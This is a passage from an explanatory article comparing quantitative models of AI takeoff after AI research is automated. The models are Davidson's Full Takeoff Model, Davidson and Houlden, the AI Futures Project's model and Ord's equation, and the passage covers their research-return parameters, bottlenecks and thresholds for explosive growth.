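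The early part of these forecasts is now almost testable. In the 2025 rerun, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, and in Kokotajlo's it does about a third during that year. A laboratory could check both figures against records of its researchers' time. This would help to place today's AI on the curve and so improve the forecast date, but it would leave r almost as uncertain as before.

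### Growth after full automation

In the rerun, partial automation barely changed the pace of progress at first. Software and hardware began to accelerate sharply only when AI could do more than 80% of research tasks. During the two years around full automation, software efficiency rose by 6 to 7 orders of magnitude and hardware by about 4, so the effective compute of the largest training run grew by about 10 orders of magnitude. About three-quarters of that growth came in the year after full automation.

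The software module matters most after full automation, where Davidson's ranking is least useful because takeoff time is measured only up to that point. The ceiling and the supply of computing power for experiments could both hold back growth on this scale, but neither is among the seven inputs.

The simulation also leaves out the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. A three-month delay hardly matters when software doubles every two years, but the median doubling time falls below three months during the last year before full automation.

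World output responds less directly. One year before full automation, when software doubles in 0.2 years, the median doubling time in Davidson's simulations is 0.3 years for operations per dollar and 0.7 years for world output. Ten years before full automation, the medians are 3.1 years and 21 years. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median time for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year is 2.4 years, with 80% of runs between 0.7 and 12.2 years. Davidson warns that the growth rates for world output are too high, because firms in the simulation start using AI for a task as soon as doing so is worthwhile.

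## What did later takeoff models keep, and what did they change?

Software research has its largest effects after full automation, but Davidson designed the 2023 simulation mainly to forecast the years before it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, writes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that neither Davidson nor *GATE* claims to model the period after full automation well. Most later work has concentrated on that period, or on the parts of the 2023 module that rested on the crudest guesses.

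*GATE* stayed closest to the original. It keeps the law of research for both software and hardware and still divides work into tasks that AI takes over one by one. Davidson set the growth of spending by hand, whereas *GATE* calculates investment inside the model and makes it costly to expand the stock of chips or other capital quickly. With its median settings, it predicts full automation in 2034.

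Three other models made bigger changes. Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress alone, starting when AI has taken over all AI research. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) connects software research to hardware research and the economy. The AI Futures Project's model separates writing code from deciding which experiments to run.

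| | Full Takeoff Model | Davidson and Houlden | Davidson and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives software growth | Cumulative research | The same law | The same law, linked to similar laws for hardware and general technology | The same law, with better judgement as a separate source of progress |
| How human and AI research combine | Task by task, ρ = −0.5 | AI does everything from the start | Task by task, ρ = 0 | Coding task by task, ρ = −2; AI replaces researchers with worse judgement |
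| Are experiments a separate input? | Yes, a fixed share of tasks | Yes, held constant | No | Yes, combined with coding |
| What ends the growth | A maximum efficiency | A maximum efficiency | Nothing in the equations | Limits of intelligence |

All four models use the law of research. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model for *AI 2027* had left it out, implicitly assuming that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Correcting this mistake, together with lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, delayed the predicted arrival of superhuman coding by about two years. Adding experiments as an input delayed it by about another year.

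### Starting from full automation

Davidson and Houlden define full automation of AI research as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The laboratory's computing power stays fixed.

A later model replaces Davidson's 2023 guesses about the size of the AI workforce with a single input. This input is how many times faster software improves after the laboratory deploys the AI than it did in 2020–2024.

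In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress only 15 times as fast, because experiments and the parallelization penalty limit the gain. They multiply labour by experiments, each raised to the power of 0.5, and set λ, the exponent for the parallelization penalty, to 0.6. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers adds a further factor of only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8.

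Other methods produced similar estimates. When five AI researchers were asked directly about AI of this kind, their estimates were equivalent to a 10-fold speed-up in software. When the interviewers asked about each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Asking researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power produced an estimate of 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

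The feedback loop is much gentler than in the 2023 module. There, if no tasks are reserved for experiments and λ is 1, doubling the AI workforce doubles the pace of research. In the new model it raises the pace by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23 times. The length of each doubling of software relative to the last is

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is 0.3, the product of the two exponents 0.5 and 0.6. The 2023 formula is the same with p equal to 1. At the new model's median r of 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% under the old formula. (This r already includes the parallelization penalty and the effect of fixed experiments, so the threshold for acceleration is still 1.)

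Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at recent rates. They assume that software and computing power have each supplied half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
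| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

In a run with every input at its median, the "explosion" is almost entirely the initial jump from deploying the AI. Software had been doubling every 3 months, in units that count better abilities as well as efficiency, so an 8-fold speed-up makes the first doubling take 11 days. Doublings get shorter for about three months, but the pace peaks only 16% above its starting level because r falls as software approaches its limits. After a year, software has doubled about 26 times, which is a little over three years of overall progress. It would have doubled 32 times if the pace had stayed at its starting level. Ten years of progress in one year generally requires a high r and distant limits as well as the initial jump.

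This model accounts for the time needed to train new AI systems, which the 2023 simulation ignored. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden require training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The results hardly change, even though laboratories must then use some of their software improvements to shorten training instead of making AI more capable.

Another variant replaces the abrupt start with a gradual one, in which AI initially speeds up software research by 10% and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of ten years of progress happening in one rises to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden think this is probably because they also raised r and moved the limits further away to match today's software.

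The new model multiplies labour by experiments, which removes the 2023 formula's ceiling on research input. In the 2023 formula, with ρ at −0.5 and a fifth of tasks reserved for experiments, a 900-fold increase in labour raises research input 19-fold, and unlimited further labour could add only another 28%. In the new model, a second 900-fold increase of the same kind would speed up progress 15-fold, as the first did.

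Davidson and Houlden also assume that more effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. That may be optimistic if laboratories have to spend a lot of computing power on producing good training data. They also hold the stock of chips fixed, which is pessimistic. The model doesn't describe how AI systems would improve software, and it can't represent a new paradigm or the exhaustion of the current one. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

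### Putting hardware back in

The Full Takeoff Model included hardware and the economy, but its three feedback loops interact in a simulation, so it is hard to see which causes explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition that shows each loop's contribution.

In their growth model, the amount of AI labour is software quality multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip. AI does a fixed share of the work in four areas: producing goods and services (f_Y), research on general technology (f_A), software research (f_S) and hardware research (f_h). Human and AI work combine as in the simple version of Davidson's 2023 rule. With labour receiving 60% of income, growth becomes explosive if

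(r_A/0.6) × f_A + f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_h × f_h > 1

where r_A, r_S and r_h are the returns to research in general technology, software and hardware. The economists use 0.32 for general technology and 5 for hardware. For software they give 0.825, from computer chess, and about 1.3, from other programs. With r_S rounded to 1, the condition is roughly

0.5 × f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_h > 1

These are the shares of work that AI would have to do:

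| What AI automates | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only, r_S = 0.825 | impossible, even at 100% |
| Software research only, r_S = 1.3 | 77% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | about 17% |
| All four areas equally | about 13% |

For software alone, the condition is r × f > 1, the same as in the simple version of the 2023 module on a fixed stock of chips. So whether automating software research is enough depends on which measurement of r one believes. The disagreement hardly matters once hardware is included. If AI did all software research and r_S were only 0.825, automating another 3.5% of hardware research would be enough.

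The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not how soon. The hardware loop could take far longer than the software loop to have an effect.

The low thresholds also depend on how easily AI work can replace scarce human work. At 13% automation, people still do 87% of the tasks, but in this model their work never becomes a hard limit on growth. With ρ at −0.5, as in the Full Takeoff Model, automating any fixed share of tasks below 100% would not be enough for explosive growth. Leaving experiments out of software research also makes explosive growth easier. Davidson and colleagues dropped these two bottlenecks, which were among the main ones in the 2023 simulation, to get a formula that anyone can check by hand.

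### Separating coding from judgement

In the 2023 module, the automated share f covers all research tasks, from writing test code to choosing a laboratory's next big project. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI will automate these at different times and that they affect progress differently. Its model tracks coding separately from "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The two combine as

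research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

where experiment throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments.

The new model's formula for coding resembles Davidson's, but with ρ at −2 instead of −0.5, so coding tasks that AI can't do are a much tighter bottleneck. If AI did half of the coding tasks with unlimited labour, effective coding labour would rise 2.8-fold, compared with 8-fold under Davidson's value. A parallelization penalty of 0.5 then reduces the 2.8 to 1.7. This is one reason partial automation speeds up research only modestly in the new model.

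Even after AI fully automates coding, the supply of experiments limits progress. The model's 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times, so the strength of this bottleneck is very uncertain.

Better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, can help get around limited compute by yielding more progress from the same chips. The model assumes that a researcher with taste at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, so a laboratory's average taste rises slowly at first, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's choices.

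Whether this can sustain acceleration depends on how fast AI's taste improves and how fast further progress gets harder. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling of effective compute multiplies AI's taste by 2^0.248, an increase of about 19%. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the difficulty of further progress by 2^0.315, an increase of about 24%. Difficulty therefore grows slightly faster than taste, and on fixed chips each doubling of software efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. Taste doubles about once every four doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before.

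The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity". It happens in 38% of simulations, though not at Lifland's median values. Davidson's 2023 figure for a software-only singularity was about 65%, but that figure covered all kinds of research labour.

Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the model lets the supply of chips grow. It gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland raises these chances to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with the wider economy, all of which Davidson tried to include.

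The most important new assumption is how fast AI's taste improves. Nobody has measured this directly, so the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Extrapolating beyond that range is even riskier. Without the model's upper limits on taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get roughly 50 times as much from each experiment. The evidence that taste follows this pattern even among people includes a survey with only 12 respondents. Coding and taste may also be the same skill at small and large scales, in which case separating them makes the model more detailed but no more accurate.

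The AI Futures Project also changed how it estimates the training requirement, which Davidson ranks as the most important input. It extrapolates METR's "time horizon" instead of comparing AI with the brain. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This method uses evidence from actual AI systems, but modelers still have to decide what horizon amounts to full automation of coding, and whether each doubling is easier than the last.

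Changing the second choice, a single parameter, can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's researcher thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and would rather measure how much AI speeds up people's work. METR's simpler model treats coding and taste as one skill, so it forecasts when AI will automate research but not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

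### The equation they share

Ord examines the equation behind most of these models. If AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency A, and the chips are fixed, the law of research becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the exponent is above 1. This gives a common scale for comparing the models on fixed chips:

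| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2023 module, r = 1.25, λ = 1, no tasks reserved for experiments | 1.20 |
| Davidson and Houlden, median inputs at the start | 1.05 |
| AI Futures Project, median inputs, improvements in taste only | 0.93 |

The last two rows replace λ with the actual effect of better software on the pace of research, 0.3 and 0.248. The comparison is approximate because the models measure software in different units, but the later models clearly have weaker feedback. They still differ in whether that feedback is strong enough for acceleration.

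An exponent above 1 produces a singularity only because the equation is a power law, as Ord shows. If progress followed

dA/dt = k × A × log(A)

growth would accelerate forever but remain finite at every date. That could happen if, for example, each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another.

Ord's point about the minimum time for each cycle of the loop also applies to the variant in which training must keep pace with software, since Davidson and Houlden set no minimum length for a training run. In the median case this hardly matters, because the pace rises by only 16%. In the fastest simulations, a minimum could prevent much of the predicted acceleration.

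All the models with a parallelization penalty also keep it fixed, though AI might change it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases in which the difficulty of dividing up research slows an explosion and cases in which it prevents one. Laboratories could invest in making research easier to divide, so forecasting the outcome may also require estimating the returns to that investment. Better research taste could also make up for some of the progress lost to the penalty.
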